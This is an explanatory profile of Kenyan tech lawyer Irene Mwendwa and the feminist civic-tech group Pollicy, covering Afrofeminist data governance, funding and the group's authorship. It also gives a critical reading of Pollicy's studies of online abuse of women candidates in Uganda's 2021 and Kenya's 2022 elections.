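# Irene Mwendwa on feminist data governance and AI harms in Africa

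## Who is Irene Mwendwa, and what is Pollicy?

Irene Mwendwa is a Kenyan technology lawyer who works on data governance, elections and the treatment of women online in Africa. Data governance means the laws, rules and practices governing who may collect, use, share and profit from data, and who is responsible for harm. She did most of her public work at Pollicy, a feminist civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda, which she led as executive director from August 2023. Civic technology is digital and data work meant to help citizens understand and influence their governments. At Pollicy she co-authored two studies of online abuse of women politicians, and in interviews she has raised the same concerns about artificial intelligence.

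### From law school to Pollicy

Mwendwa comes from Machakos, about 63 kilometres southeast of Nairobi, and studied law at Kenyatta University. In *Irene Mwendwa wants to prove the internet's design is a women's rights issue* (2026), a profile by the Nigerian technology site TechCabal, she says she wanted to understand how people who share neither a culture nor a language live in some kind of order. She later asked the same question about the internet, where jurisdiction is unclear and few rules are binding.

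It is unclear when Mwendwa joined Pollicy, but she worked on its study of Uganda's 2021 general election, which suggests she was working with the organisation by about then. By 2023 she was running its strategic initiatives and its feminist movement building. The Transform Africa Summit listed her as director of that programme for a panel on African data governance on Thursday 27 April, a date that matches the 2023 calendar. She introduced herself in much the same way that year on a podcast from Development Gateway, a non-profit that works on data for development. Her biography in an undated interview for the International Forum for Democratic Studies' *Forum Q&A* gives her earlier title as program manager for feminist movement building and advocacy. She may have held the two titles in turn.

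Mwendwa became executive director on 1 August 2023, when Pollicy's founder, Neema Iyer, stepped down. In *Reflecting on My Journey as Founder and Leader*, Iyer (2023) praised Mwendwa's feminist background and leadership, but gave equal attention to her international network, her skill in building partnerships and her knowledge of funders. Iyer seems to present her mainly as a coalition-builder and fundraiser, though she is also a lawyer. Iyer stayed on as a board member and adviser.

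It is doubtful whether Mwendwa still holds the post. She signed the annual report that Pollicy published in July 2025. The TechCabal profile of April 2026 describes her work on platform governance (how platforms deal with governments and users, and under what rules) and a new portfolio on women political leaders, but doesn't name an employer. In August 2026 the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen (2026) quoted Neema Iyer as Pollicy's executive director at the opening of a festival in Zanzibar. A year earlier the IGF, the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, had listed Iyer only as founder and adviser, so the newspaper was probably not repeating an old title. Undated biographies from the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, and from the German development magazine D+C still list Mwendwa as Pollicy's head, but such pages are often out of date.

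Mwendwa most likely left the directorship between July 2025 and August 2026, though a single newspaper could have got her title wrong. The exact date and her current employer are unclear, so her April 2026 comments to TechCabal are safer to treat as her own views than as Pollicy's position.

In the same profile, Mwendwa explains why she calls herself a tech lawyer. She says people in the rooms where she argues her case call her an activist to diminish her, because the word suggests someone emotional and without expertise. She replies that some tech lawyers work on profits and some on infrastructure, while she works on "tech and society". She seems to object to the low status the word implies rather than to activism itself, since her job title at Pollicy included "feminist movement building", which most people would call activism. The two biographies describe partnerships, policy and legal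 frameworks, and advice to governments and multilateral bodies. Neither mentions litigation, so "lawyer" here does not mean someone who argues cases in court.

### What Pollicy stands for

Iyer, a technologist and artist, dates Pollicy's founding to 2017, which fits the organisation's celebration of its seventh anniversary in 2024. Pollicy (2026), in an anniversary magazine, gives the year as 2016, but there is less evidence for that date.

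Pollicy's name combines opinion polling and policy making, Mwendwa told the International Forum for Democratic Studies. For Create Your Kampala, one of Iyer's favourite projects, staff asked residents what they thought of public services, painted the answers as murals with them, and brought in local officials to discuss improvements. In the Forum interview, Mwendwa too described the mission as better government services. The formal mission in the 2024 annual report, which she signed (Pollicy, 2025), is much wider: to advance how people conceptualise, use and reproduce data so that societies become more just. Pollicy began by teaching people to use data, but in her opening message to the report Mwendwa also asks whose interests data serves and who bears the costs, and she calls feminist data governance a political act, not a technical fix.

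Pollicy describes its outlook as Afrofeminist. Afrofeminism is feminist thought that starts from the varied lives of African women and links patriarchy to colonialism, race and class. The best-known book on it is *Decolonization and Afro-Feminism* (2020), by the Ugandan legal scholar Sylvia Tamale. Iyer discussed the idea more informally in a podcast interview, Mackereth's *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy*. She said the phrase "woman of colour" implies that somewhere there is a colourless woman for whom the movement exists. Mainstream feminism also tends to leave out things African women have lived through, above all colonialism, and Iyer suggests that in some places women and men may have been more equal before it. She is wary even of equality with men as a goal, because class and ethnicity divide Ugandan men so deeply that she asks which man a woman is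 supposed to equal. She prefers to define feminism as freedom.

Iyer applies this to technology with the example of a Silicon Valley developer who has never been to Africa. The developer will tend to assume fast connections, cheap data, recent phones and users who read English, and will test the product on people who fit those assumptions.

Mwendwa is less definite about the theory. On the Development Gateway podcast she conceded that nobody has properly defined feminist technology, and offered a working principle instead, that everyone deserves to enjoy the internet and that people whom society has traditionally excluded should help to shape the solutions. Few people would oppose the first half, but the second is more demanding because it gives those people a say in design. She can also generalise in a way that fits poorly with the idea of varied lives. She told TechCabal that African women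 are colourful and excitable, and that data built to a white male standard misses this. She may well be right about the standard, but a dataset that recorded African women as excitable would be little better.

Two more terms matter in all of Pollicy's writing about statistics. Sex-disaggregated data are statistics reported separately for women and men. Gender data also show the norms and power relations behind the differences. Mwendwa values them for this reason, telling the International Forum that gender data "draws out power dynamics". She added that government agencies outside national statistics offices seldom work with gender data.

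A training session near Kampala shows the difference between sex-disaggregated data and gender data. On Pollicy's blog, Annex Kemanzi (2026) described a workshop for women who had just won seats on local councils. Many of them already had phones but hesitated to use them for politics. They doubted their skills and worried about privacy, and Kemanzi also points to norms that discourage women from speaking in public, the risk of harassment, and the time taken up by family duties. Phone ownership figures for women and men are sex-disaggregated data, and an official who had only those figures might conclude that the digital divide had closed. A survey that also recorded why the women hesitated would produce gender data.

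### Games, murals and a festival

Much of Pollicy's research looks like that of other policy organisations. In 2024 it worked with media and women's groups on the Afrofeminist Internet Scorecard, which compared seven countries: Uganda, Kenya, Tanzania, Cameroon, Mozambique, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to the Pollicy annual report, the partners found a gender gap in access across these countries, growing online abuse, and weakly enforced laws that do not address gender. They then set up groups in each country to act on the findings.

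Pollicy uses games and art to present its work. Iyer told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that many subjects in emerging technology are complex or full of jargon, so she turned to creative media. *Digital SafeTea* is a browser game in which players guide three characters from different African settings through online threats. In *Choose Your Own Fake News*, players follow East African characters who encounter misinformation, and *Where Is My Data?* teaches privacy with a deck of cards. Pollicy has also opened an Afrofeminist Data Museum, a travelling exhibition whose first edition included an augmented-reality artwork about African women's contributions to digital life.

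Pollicy takes the same approach to training. Its staff taught the new councillors near Kampala in Luganda, the local language. The training covered password and privacy settings and included practice in spotting false stories on WhatsApp and TikTok. For journalists, Pollicy and the Pan Africa Center for AI Ethics ran a week-long online workshop on AI in the newsroom, with more than 50 participants. ROSA, a direct service for women in politics who face online violence, offers them resources and emergency money and passes their reports on to the social media companies.

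The festival is the most public part of this work. It began in 2019 as DataFest Kampala, grew into the continental DataFest Africa, and drew nearly 1,000 people in person and online in Nairobi in 2024. It has since joined with Data Tamasha, according to APC's *Data Tamasha Africa 2026*, and Pollicy now runs the combined event with Tanzania Data Lab. Pollicy's *Terms of Reference for Data Tamasha Africa 2026 Curators* (2026) asked volunteer curators to look beyond the usual panels and seek out women, young people, informal workers and grassroots leaders as speakers. The Citizen reported more than 300 delegates from 30 countries at the Zanzibar edition in August 2026.

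Pollicy says it has done more than 100 projects in eight years, which is a lot for a small organisation. The annual report covers attendance, publications and launches. It does not show whether people who played the games or attended the training were any safer online afterwards, or whether a government changed a rule because of the research.

### Who pays, and why it matters

Pollicy depends on outside money, much of it foreign. The Ford Foundation gave it $200,000 in core support for November 2023 to October 2025, starting three months after Mwendwa took over. Core support pays for an organisation's general work, so it can be spent more freely than a project grant. Ford described the purposes broadly as civic space, data governance, feminist internet policy, and economic and labour justice in Kenya and Uganda. The United States Agency for International Development helped fund a narrower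 project, in which Pollicy and its Kenyan partner Nendo profiled the people who abuse women content creators in Kenya.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the awkward name on the list. The project page for Pollicy's *Afro Feminist Data Futures*, a study of how feminist movements in sub-Saharan Africa use data, lists Meta as the partner. The page gives no sum and doesn't explain what the partnership involved. One aim of the study was to advise private technology companies on how to share their non-commercial datasets. Iyer also sat on Meta's Global Women's Safety Advisory Board in 2025, according to the IGF.

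Mwendwa's public statements give little sign that this has softened the criticism. As a Pollicy director in 2023, she called Africa's existing data frameworks exploitative and disempowering, and she objected that platforms had shut researchers out. She told Development Gateway that after Uganda's 2021 election Pollicy could still collect posts in bulk from the platforms for research, but two years later it could not.

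Money can also shape which questions an organisation asks, and there is more reason for concern about this. Iyer told Mackereth that African civil society often cannot set its own agenda because it has to follow the donors. She gave the example of a call for proposals on disinformation that focused on China and Russia, a quarrel she thought African groups had no time for. The Meta partnership raises a similar concern. A study of how companies might share data better starts from the fact that they hold the data, and a harsher critic might have first asked whether they should. But Pollicy also has practical reasons to keep talking to platforms. Its researchers need data that only the companies can release, and ROSA is of little use to a threatened candidate if nobody at the company reads the report.

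By mid-2025, the more pressing problem was probably a shortage of money. In its annual report, Pollicy refers to difficult financial times and changing donor priorities, and its board had discussed how geopolitics was affecting funding for digital projects.

### Who wrote what

Mwendwa directs Pollicy, but not everything it publishes under its own name is her work. She co-wrote the two election studies, *Amplified Abuse* on Uganda's 2021 general election and *Byte Bullies* on Kenya's in 2022, and shares credit for their findings with her colleagues.

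People other than Mwendwa wrote most of Pollicy's better-known work on data and AI. The reading list that accompanies Mackereth's interview credits *Afrofeminist Data Futures* to Iyer and G. Achieng, *Exploring the Future of Data Governance in Africa* to F. Borokini and B. Saturday, and *Engendering Artificial Intelligence* to Borokini, S. Nabulega and Achieng. Iyer also worked with colleagues on *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams*, a study of how outsiders extract value from Africa's digital economy. Mwendwa seems to have had this study in mind in 2023 when she cited research by Pollicy's founder on data that leaves the continent to serve the global North. In June 2026, Bonnita Nyamwire argued for a women's network on data governance in a post on Pollicy's blog about the handbook *Gender Data Futures*.

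*Unlocking the Power in Gender Data*, a Pollicy report that examines data governance through an Afrofeminist lens, needs to be attributed more carefully. The annual report presents it as the organisation's work and names neither authors nor reviewers. A reviewer credit would not make the argument Mwendwa's, because a reviewer comments on a draft and may disagree with parts of the final text.

Mwendwa's own views are easiest to find in her interviews with Development Gateway in 2023, with the International Forum while she was Pollicy's executive director, and with TechCabal in 2026. Her signed message in the annual report is another source, although she was speaking there for the whole organisation. The International Forum condensed and edited its interview. "Pollicy" repeatedly appears as "policy" in the Development Gateway transcript, so her exact wording there is less reliable than her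 general point.

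## What does Afrofeminist data governance ask for?

Mwendwa told the International Forum for Democratic Studies that most government agencies work with whatever general data other bodies share with them, and that public servants and community leaders have a limited understanding of data. As a result, she argued, their policies tend to leave unequal relations between women and men unaddressed.

She also objects to data extractivism, the practice of taking data from communities that gain little or nothing from its use. She told the Forum that popular apps already collect plenty of data from Africans, and that companies exchange it through partnerships whose benefits to African societies are hard to identify. In Development Gateway's *Episode 3 Transcript* (2023), she proposed that data collected in Africa should first improve life and innovation there, and only then serve multinationals. The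 principle is attractive but hard to apply as a rule, because a ministry in Nairobi and a company in California can use the same dataset at the same time. The order of use matters less than who can access the data and who earns from it.

Mwendwa names no particular deal, but *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (Iyer, Chair and Achieng, 2021) gives an example from Uganda. The ride-hailing service SafeBoda passed its customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses to CleverTap, an American company, and the government's information technology authority confirmed the disclosure. Data extraction can evidently begin with a local service as well as a foreign platform.

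Her most practical point is about online abuse. With good gender data, she said, designers and governments could tackle the problem without "having to go back to the women who have suffered", and platforms could stop abuse before it reached anyone. But much of that data can only come from women who have suffered abuse. One of the people Iyer and colleagues interviewed found it hard to record cases without making victims recount their trauma. Gender data could at best let a woman tell her story just once, and only if the agencies that needed her account shared it.

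Mwendwa put less weight on harm in an online talk with Ololade Faniyi, a scholar of African feminism and technology, on 13 November 2025. The University of Cape Town's announcement (2025) called Mwendwa a lawyer and tech policy advocate and did not mention Pollicy. According to the university's recap, *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), Faniyi argued that global AI governance rests on assumptions about value and progress that exclude African visions of technology. Mwendwa acknowledged surveillance and online violence but refused to treat African women mainly as victims. She talked about feminist organising, online communities and everyday life on the internet. For both speakers, sovereignty included who gets to imagine the future of technology, and on what ethical terms, as well as who owns or controls data. The recap is abstract and quotes neither of them, so it is hard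 to know how much of this wording is theirs.

### What Pollicy heard in four countries

Pollicy's fullest statement of the approach is Bobina Zulfa's *Unlocking the Power in Gender Data* (2024), which Mwendwa and six other people reviewed. Zulfa studied Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia through four focus groups and twelve interviews, an average of three interviews per country. The participants included policymakers, lawyers, journalists, human rights defenders and data analysts from private companies. Zulfa admits that most respondents knew little about gender data or data governance, and she warns against generalising from them to the continent. Her study can show what kinds of problem exist, and some of the quotations are telling, but it can't show how common the problems are.

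Larger studies support some of the findings. Zulfa reports that even sex-disaggregated data is scarce and that hardly any policies require it. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Data2X, an organisation that promotes gender data. The study examined national databases in 15 African countries and found sex-disaggregated figures for only 52 percent of the indicators where gender was relevant.

All four of Zulfa's countries have data protection acts, but enforcement is weak. She blames ministries that lack money, agencies with overlapping mandates, regulators with little independence, and policymakers who know too little about data. Mwendwa had complained of weak enforcement on the podcast a year earlier. The problem probably extends well beyond these four countries. In 2021 Iyer and colleagues counted 28 African states with a data protection law, only 15 of which had set up an authority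 to enforce it. The number of countries with such laws has since risen to about 38 out of 55, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Yet people in African institutions surveyed for *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) still listed stronger data protection laws among their priorities. They may have a point, because the existing laws also have gaps. Zulfa notes that they concentrate on information that identifies a person and leave out anonymised and aggregated data. None of her four countries had an explicit rule on gender-based violence committed through technology.

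Respondents also complained that governments had copied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. One Kenyan explained that governments tend to adopt rules unchanged when they are short of time or money, or keen to attract investment. That is plausible, but Zulfa names no provision of the GDPR that suits African conditions badly. Côte d'Ivoire, one of the countries she covers, can't have copied the GDPR in its first law, which it passed in 2013.

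A more concrete complaint concerns infrastructure. African countries rely heavily on data centres owned by Western companies or governments. Participants in the Zambian focus group said officials were so focused on the benefits of going paperless that they hardly discussed how to protect national data. Governments are now trying to build their own storage, and some are also backing away from open data, which anyone may reuse. A Kenyan respondent who negotiates treaties said governments suspect that if they publish their data, someone abroad will use it to build a product that they end up buying. Panellists in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) saw a similar danger in CC0, a licence that lets anyone use African language data without owing anything in return.

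Closing off data would also hurt feminist groups, which already struggle to get figures from ministries and companies. A focus group participant told Iyer and colleagues that telecom companies ask customers registering a SIM card whether they are men or women, then tell researchers they have no such data.

### Six pillars and one data breach

One of Zulfa's Zambian respondents described weak enforcement after a data breach at a large mobile-money operator, which lets people store and send money by phone. Zambia had a Data Protection Act and several regulators, but the people in the room felt they were "making up things as we go" because nobody had written down the steps to follow. Zulfa does not name the operator or say what leaked. Suppose the records included names and balances, and one customer was a market trader who kept her savings secret from her husband. Zulfa proposes six pillars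 of Afrofeminist data governance. She doesn't apply them to the breach, but it is a fair test of what they would change.

Under data justice, Zulfa wants institutions to look beyond equal treatment, consider past and present harms, and seek redress for the people harmed. After a breach, a company might send every customer the same text message. Data justice would require someone to find out who had lost the most and whether earlier failures had hit the same people. The trader would then have a stronger claim than a customer who only had to change a PIN. Zulfa doesn't say how far back to look or who would pay.

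Data literacy would give citizens and policymakers enough knowledge to take part in decisions about data. The trader would know that she could complain, and to whom. In an earlier Pollicy survey of 3,306 women in five countries, which Iyer and colleagues cite, 95 percent of the Ugandans and 86 percent of the Senegalese knew of no law or policy to protect them online. But in Zambia the people improvising already knew the law. They lacked a procedure, and better-informed customers could not have supplied one. Teaching people to protect themselves can also put more work on victims, which Mwendwa wants to avoid.

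The third pillar, situated knowledge, rests on the idea that what people know depends on their circumstances and their bodies. Investigators would talk to affected women as well as count the leaked records. They would need the trader to explain why a visible balance puts her in danger, because a log can show only that her account was exposed. This pillar would probably improve the response more than any other, although interviews take time and the operator would first have to close the leak.

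Decoloniality means giving weight to local and Indigenous knowledge and no longer treating Western ways of knowing as the standard. A regulator might take spoken testimony in Bemba or Nyanja, and write rules for families who share a phone instead of assuming one owner per device. In a real investigation, decoloniality would be hard to tell apart from situated knowledge. More surprisingly, Zulfa doesn't use this or any other pillar to directly address who owns the servers, though her respondents worried so much about it.

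Legal plurality would mean recognising forms of justice outside the state courts. Zulfa calls these "community justice" and attributes them to *wananchi*, Swahili for ordinary people. She expects them to be cheaper, faster and more familiar than courts, which matters because women have historically had poor access to legal services. The trader could take her complaint to a local forum.

This is the weakest of the six. A local forum has little power over a national phone company, and the trader might have to explain her secret savings to her neighbours or her husband's relatives. Zulfa herself defines patriarchy as male authority that works through institutions, including legal, cultural and religious ones, and a customary forum can easily be one. She supports her claims for community justice with a 2005 conference paper and offers no specific safeguard for women. She does want legal frameworks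 grounded in intersectionality, the idea that sexism, class, race and other inequalities combine, and for many women the alternative to a local forum is no hearing at all. But the trader would still need a right to refuse the forum and go straight to the regulator.

Mwendwa has not filled this gap either. When the host of the Development Gateway podcast asked her what individuals lose in systems built around communities, she talked about dependence on technology companies and the need to involve excluded groups, but did not answer that part of the question.

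The last pillar, feminist movement building, is meant to supply people to push for everything else. Women's groups could collect complaints from traders across Zambia and press the regulator to write the procedure it lacked. Zulfa concedes that feminist organisations are falling behind in data and technical skills. Lack of funding is part of the reason. A member of a trans movement told Iyer and colleagues that donors usually respond to proposals for data collection by saying that such work is not their priority.

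None of the six pillars has a named enforcer, a deadline or a penalty. This omission is serious in the Zambian case, where people needed to know who must warn customers, how soon, and what happens to an operator that doesn't. Zulfa comes closer to addressing this in her closing section, "From principle to practice", where she wants companies to look for likely harm to at-risk groups in advance and a space where the holders of data negotiate with the people it describes. But she lists these as desired outcomes and doesn't say who should deliver them.

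Zulfa would answer that she offers the pillars as building blocks to support thinking. Mwendwa and Faniyi took a similar approach in their online talk, offering tools for questioning AI instead of blueprints, according to the University of Cape Town. This is a reasonable defence of an essay, but not much help to a regulator dealing with a breach. Pollicy's head of research, Bonnita Nyamwire, was more specific in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #37 Her Data, Her Policies* (2024). She wanted governments to build gender into the planning of national statistics, train the people who collect data, and bring women's organisations into the design of data projects. Those steps would help with gender data, but the operator could not have used them to decide what to do.

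### How the ideas developed

Pollicy began with the narrower question of how African feminist movements use data. For the 2021 study, Iyer and colleagues interviewed 20 people and ran four online focus groups, with five feminist organisations as advisers. (On the podcast, Mwendwa described a 2021 study with more than 200 participants, so she either meant another project or misspoke.) The researchers recommended independent data centres that answer to citizens, and "data collaboratives" through which movements would pool the data they collect.

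Zulfa then helped extend the approach to AI. She gathered opinions for a governance framework at a session that Mwendwa moderated, recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Afro Feminist AI Governance Challenges and Lessons* (2022). The best argument in Sinha and Zulfa's *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, which does not credit Mwendwa, is about consent. Feminist writers on sexual violence have long held that agreement means little when one side has no real power to refuse. Sinha and Zulfa apply this to the contracts platforms impose on users, and to Uganda's digital identity card, without which people can lose access to healthcare and welfare payments.

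They also propose that governments assess the impact of AI systems before and after introducing them, with a standards body responsible for the assessments, and that data trusts manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. Sinha and Zulfa favour communal governance but warn that full communal ownership could waste data, so they suggest a mixed arrangement. Zulfa's 2024 pillars are vaguer than her earlier co-written work.

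Pollicy's *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023) followed a two-day festival with 25 participants. Its ten declarations cover topics ranging from flexible funding to joy as a form of resistance. One begins "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" but ends by committing the signatories to lobby for data centres in Africa, a goal most people would call data sovereignty. The term may refer here to the power that companies and states hold over other people's data. Mwendwa and Faniyi later kept the term and tried to redefine it, which is less confusing.

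All these texts owe a good deal to *Data Feminism* (2020), by the American scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. They set out seven principles for people who work with data: study power, contest it, take feeling and bodily experience seriously, question binaries and rankings, draw on many points of view, keep data in its context, and show whose work produced it. Zulfa opens her account of decoloniality with their rule that the most complete knowledge combines many perspectives and gives priority to local and Indigenous ones. Pollicy's writers put colonial history at the centre and go further into law and political organising, while the seven principles are mainly about how to do data science. When Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) revised their principles for AI, they proposed adding principles on consent and environmental impact, both of which Sinha and Zulfa had already discussed.

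Zulfa's report is more cautious about gender. Data feminism requires people "to challenge the gender binary", as quoted in *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024), a study of accessibility research. Zulfa states that she will use a binary approach in her paper. The 2021 study and the manifesto both include people who don't fit the binary.

### The risk of being counted

Better data could help those people most, but it may also put them at the greatest risk. A member of a trans movement told Iyer and colleagues that "we need this data" for society to count and accept them. Governments can more easily deny the needs of people who are missing from statistics. But a hostile police force could also use a record of who is trans. Iyer and colleagues call this problem the "paradox of exposure", a term they take from D'Ignazio and Klein. They also cite allegations that the Chinese company Huawei helped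 the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which led to arrests. The mobile-money breach also shows the risk of collecting more data, since any extra details the operator had recorded about its customers' lives could have leaked too.

Iyer and colleagues argue that women should have full control over their personal data, and that independent centres should hold data for public use. But independence is difficult to guarantee, and they note that Africa's data protection authorities lack standard structures to secure it. Sinha and Zulfa give a stronger answer in their discussion of identity cards. They propose that people reveal only what a service needs, such as an age range when the stakes are low, since nobody can leak or seize information that was never collected. Researchers could likewise survey trans people about their needs without keeping their names. In a small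 district, though, a table that shows one trans resident may still identify that person, and Zulfa found that data protection laws mostly do not address aggregated data of this kind.

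## What did her election studies find about online abuse of women politicians?

Most of the figures behind Mwendwa's warnings about online harm come from two studies she co-wrote at Pollicy, with support from the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. She wrote the Ugandan study with five co-authors and the Kenyan one with three. Both measure online violence against women in politics, meaning abuse, threats, sexual harassment or falsehoods that push women out of political life. "Violence" here mostly refers to words, and in Uganda the researchers counted a comment as sexual violence if it referred to someone's gender, sexual acts or sexual anatomy.

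### Uganda's "scientific" election

Uganda voted on 14 January 2021. Because of the pandemic, the electoral commission told candidates to campaign through television, radio and social media instead of holding large rallies, and Ugandans called this a "scientific election". In *Amplified Abuse*, Kakande, Achieng and colleagues (2021) tracked politicians on Facebook and Twitter (now X) from 1 December 2020 to 30 January 2021.

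The researchers calculated that a representative sample required 336 of the 2,667 candidates, but they found only 152 candidates' accounts with comments to study. Half of these were women's, and the researchers had to include women running for councillor or mayor to get that many. They then added 50 accounts of journalists, influencers and ministers. The final sample had 118 Twitter and 84 Facebook accounts, 101 for each sex. It doesn't represent candidates in general, since few were active online and a quarter of the accounts didn't belong to candidates. The communications regulator also shut down the internet for five days around the vote, which left a gap in the data.

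The team collected nearly 370,000 comments and replies. Their sentiment software, built for English, marked many abusive comments in Ugandan languages as neutral, so research assistants sorted half the data by hand. A machine-learning model trained on their labels sorted the rest. Kakande and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the model, so readers can't tell how many comments it mislabeled.

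Sexual violence affected 18 percent of women's accounts and 8 percent of men's. If those percentages cover all 101 accounts for each sex, that is about 18 women and 8 men, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Trolling (50 percent versus 41) and body shaming (14 percent versus 11) also affected women more often. Men received more insults and hate speech (38 percent versus 34) and far more satire (43 percent versus 27). On Twitter alone, men had slightly more body shaming than women, 8 percent versus 7, according to a summary by Pollicy.

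Some of the categories are very loose. "Trolling" covered any negative comment that fitted no other category. *Amplified Abuse* gives the example "You've totally lost relevance", which a voter might fairly tell any politician. Satire, another of the categories, is a normal part of politics. Without those two, men lead only on insults and hate speech, by four points, and the clearest difference is that women got more sexual comments. On each platform, the group that got more comments also got more of the abuse. Men received 84 percent of Twitter replies and 86 percent of the negative ones, while women received 73 percent of Facebook comments and 77 percent of the negative ones.

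The study also describes cases of gendered disinformation, meaning false or misleading claims that use sexist stereotypes to discredit women in public life. Its main example is Nabillah Naggayi, a candidate for mayor of Kampala, whom opponents accused of being a mole for another party. The accusation may well have been false, but men face it too, and it uses no obvious stereotype about women. People also circulated an old video about the failed marriage of Nancy Kalembe, the only woman running for president, to derail her campaign. This attack was plainly sexist, but it referred to a real divorce.

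### Kenya's 2022 election

The second study found a much wider gap between women and men. In *Byte Bullies*, Kakande, Nyamwire and colleagues (2023) searched Facebook and Twitter for the names on the official list of candidates for the 9 August 2022 election, and checked photographs and posts to confirm who owned each account. They selected 268 accounts and collected the comments and replies posted between 9 July and 9 September.

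To help the researchers recognise abuse, local leaders and members of women's rights organisations met in Nairobi on 5 October and listed abusive words and phrases in English and Swahili. Mwendwa probably led this session, since Awino and Mujesia (2022) describe her moderating a Pollicy workshop on online abuse of women leaders that day. The researchers then used a machine-learning classifier to sort the comments into types of abuse. Again they give no accuracy figure, and there is none on the study's online dashboard, although Pollicy invites visitors to try the classifier there.

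The table gives the number of accounts that received each form of abuse, worked out from the percentages in *Byte Bullies*.

| Form of abuse | Facebook: women (of 70) | Facebook: men (of 79) | Twitter: women (of 51) | Twitter: men (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual violence | 18 (25.7%) | 1 (1.3%) | 22 (43.1%) | 1 (1.5%) |
| Insults or hate speech | 15 (21.4%) | 11 (13.9%) | 30 (58.8%) | 15 (22.1%) |
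| Trolling | 32 (45.7%) | 22 (27.8%) | 32 (62.8%) | 41 (60.3%) |
| Disinformation | 23 (32.9%) | 16 (20.3%) | 23 (45.1%) | 16 (23.5%) |
| Any of these | 39 (55.7%) | 28 (35.4%) | not given | not given |

The gap in sexual abuse is far too large to be due to chance. The amount candidates posted can't easily explain it either, because men were more active on both platforms. On Twitter, however, men and women were trolled almost equally.

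The word list is a bigger worry, because the researchers drew it up after the vote, when they already knew which women had suffered the most notorious attacks. The timing did let them include slurs that Kenyans had actually used. A list of gendered insults from women's rights groups may also catch abuse of women more reliably than abuse of men. Uganda's list, also compiled after the vote, did include sexual slurs against men, but the Kenyan report doesn't print its list. Any such bias could have widened the gap, though it would have to be extreme to explain a difference of 40 women's accounts to two men's.

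The disinformation figures are much weaker. Kakande and colleagues describe no fact-checking step, and the words they link to disinformation include "corruption", "money" and "billions". Many of these came from replies to Anne Waiguru, one of the two most heavily targeted women, about a scandal at the National Youth Service. A list of words can't separate a false rumour from a fair question about public money. The replies to the other woman, Martha Karua, running mate of the presidential candidate Raila Odinga, are much better evidence of sexism because they attacked her age, looks and marital status.

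All these numbers are counts of accounts, so an account that received one abusive comment counts the same as one that received a thousand. They also cover only politicians whom the researchers could find online. Global Voices' *How gendered disinformation on social media harms Kenyan women seeking political office* (2024) omitted that limit when it reported that two in five women candidates had experienced sexual harassment on Twitter. The study found sexual harassment on 22 of 51 accounts.

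### What 29 women said

Kakande and colleagues also questioned 29 elected women, 13 in interviews and 16 through an online form. All but two had experienced online abuse. They said it came mostly from local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. The classifier was run only on public comments on candidates' accounts, so the counts may miss much of the worst abuse.

Ten women said that some or all of the abuse had moved offline. In one case, someone circulated doctored pictures of a politician having sex with a man other than her husband. Her husband beat her and divorced her, and she lost her seat. Seven women had cut back on social media during the campaign, especially on announcing where they would appear, because they feared physical attack. One described an ambush in which her driver was shot in the hand. Hiding the time and place of a rally seriously hurts a candidate because her supporters can't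 find it either.

Other women left a platform. One deactivated her Facebook account after a false story spread that her husband had caught her in a hotel with another man and drawn a pistol. Mwendwa has described the same pattern among women leaders, saying, "Many of them stopped using the apps and stopped organizing online," as quoted in Latin Times' *People find us easy targets*. The answers from Kenya support a milder version of this, with seven of 29 women cutting back. But the researchers spoke only to women who had won office, so the answers exclude those whom abuse had driven out of politics.

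Separate research had similar findings. According to UN Women's *Online harassment risks pushing Kenyan women out of politics* (2023), an analysis by a Kenyan partner organisation found that some women leaders had left politics and others had stayed off the internet. Siasa Place, another Kenyan group, reported more online gender-based violence than usual around the 2022 vote (Teyie, *There was rise in online GBV during August polls*, 2022).

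The evidence that abuse led women to withdraw from social media is weaker for Uganda. In Rest of World's *New study suggests how harassment keeps women politicians offline in Uganda*, one of Pollicy's researchers wrote that women's low use of social media "could be related" to abuse. Women candidates tweeted less than half as often as men in December 2020, but on Facebook, 68 percent of women's accounts posted at least weekly, compared with 50 percent of men's. *Amplified Abuse* suggests that illiteracy, language and poor connections may explain the low use of Twitter, since many of the women were rural councillors.

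### Did abuse cost women power?

*Byte Bullies* reports that 72.7 percent of the women who lost experienced disinformation on Facebook, 75 percent sexual harassment and 77.4 percent trolling. A short summary of the study, also titled *Byte Bullies* (Pollicy, 2023), repeats these figures, which appear to be the wrong way round.

The chart behind these figures divides the women who suffered each kind of abuse into those who lost and those who won. For disinformation, the shares are 72.7 and 27.3 percent, which add up to 100, so 72.7 percent is almost certainly the share of women hit by disinformation who lost. The counts fit this reading, because 16 of 22 women is 72.7 percent, and disinformation reached 23 women's accounts on Facebook.

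The difference matters because most candidates in a crowded election lose. If about three-quarters of all 70 women lost, abuse was no more common among losers than among winners. Kakande and colleagues don't report what share of the 70 lost, so the chart can't show a link in either direction. Their figures on age have the same flaw. They found no visible link between abuse on Twitter and election results, and the Ugandan study found no significant difference between women who won and women who lost.

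Even a correct figure would not show that abuse made anyone lose a seat. Active candidates attract more comments of every kind, and a woman who is already unpopular may draw more abuse. To test for cause, researchers would have to follow similar candidates over time, including women who considered running and decided against it. The national results don't settle the question either, because women's share of elected posts might have risen faster without the abuse. In *Gender gains overshadowed by constitutional violation*, Memusi and Madsen (2022) report that the share rose slowly in Kenya in 2022 despite the violence, and they also blame parties that ignore the gender quota.

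Women's share of cabinet posts worldwide fell from 23.3 percent in 2024 to 22.9 percent in 2025, according to UN Women figures cited by TechCabal. The site reports that Mwendwa was not surprised, and that she attributes women's losses in those years to coordinated online attacks that go unpunished.

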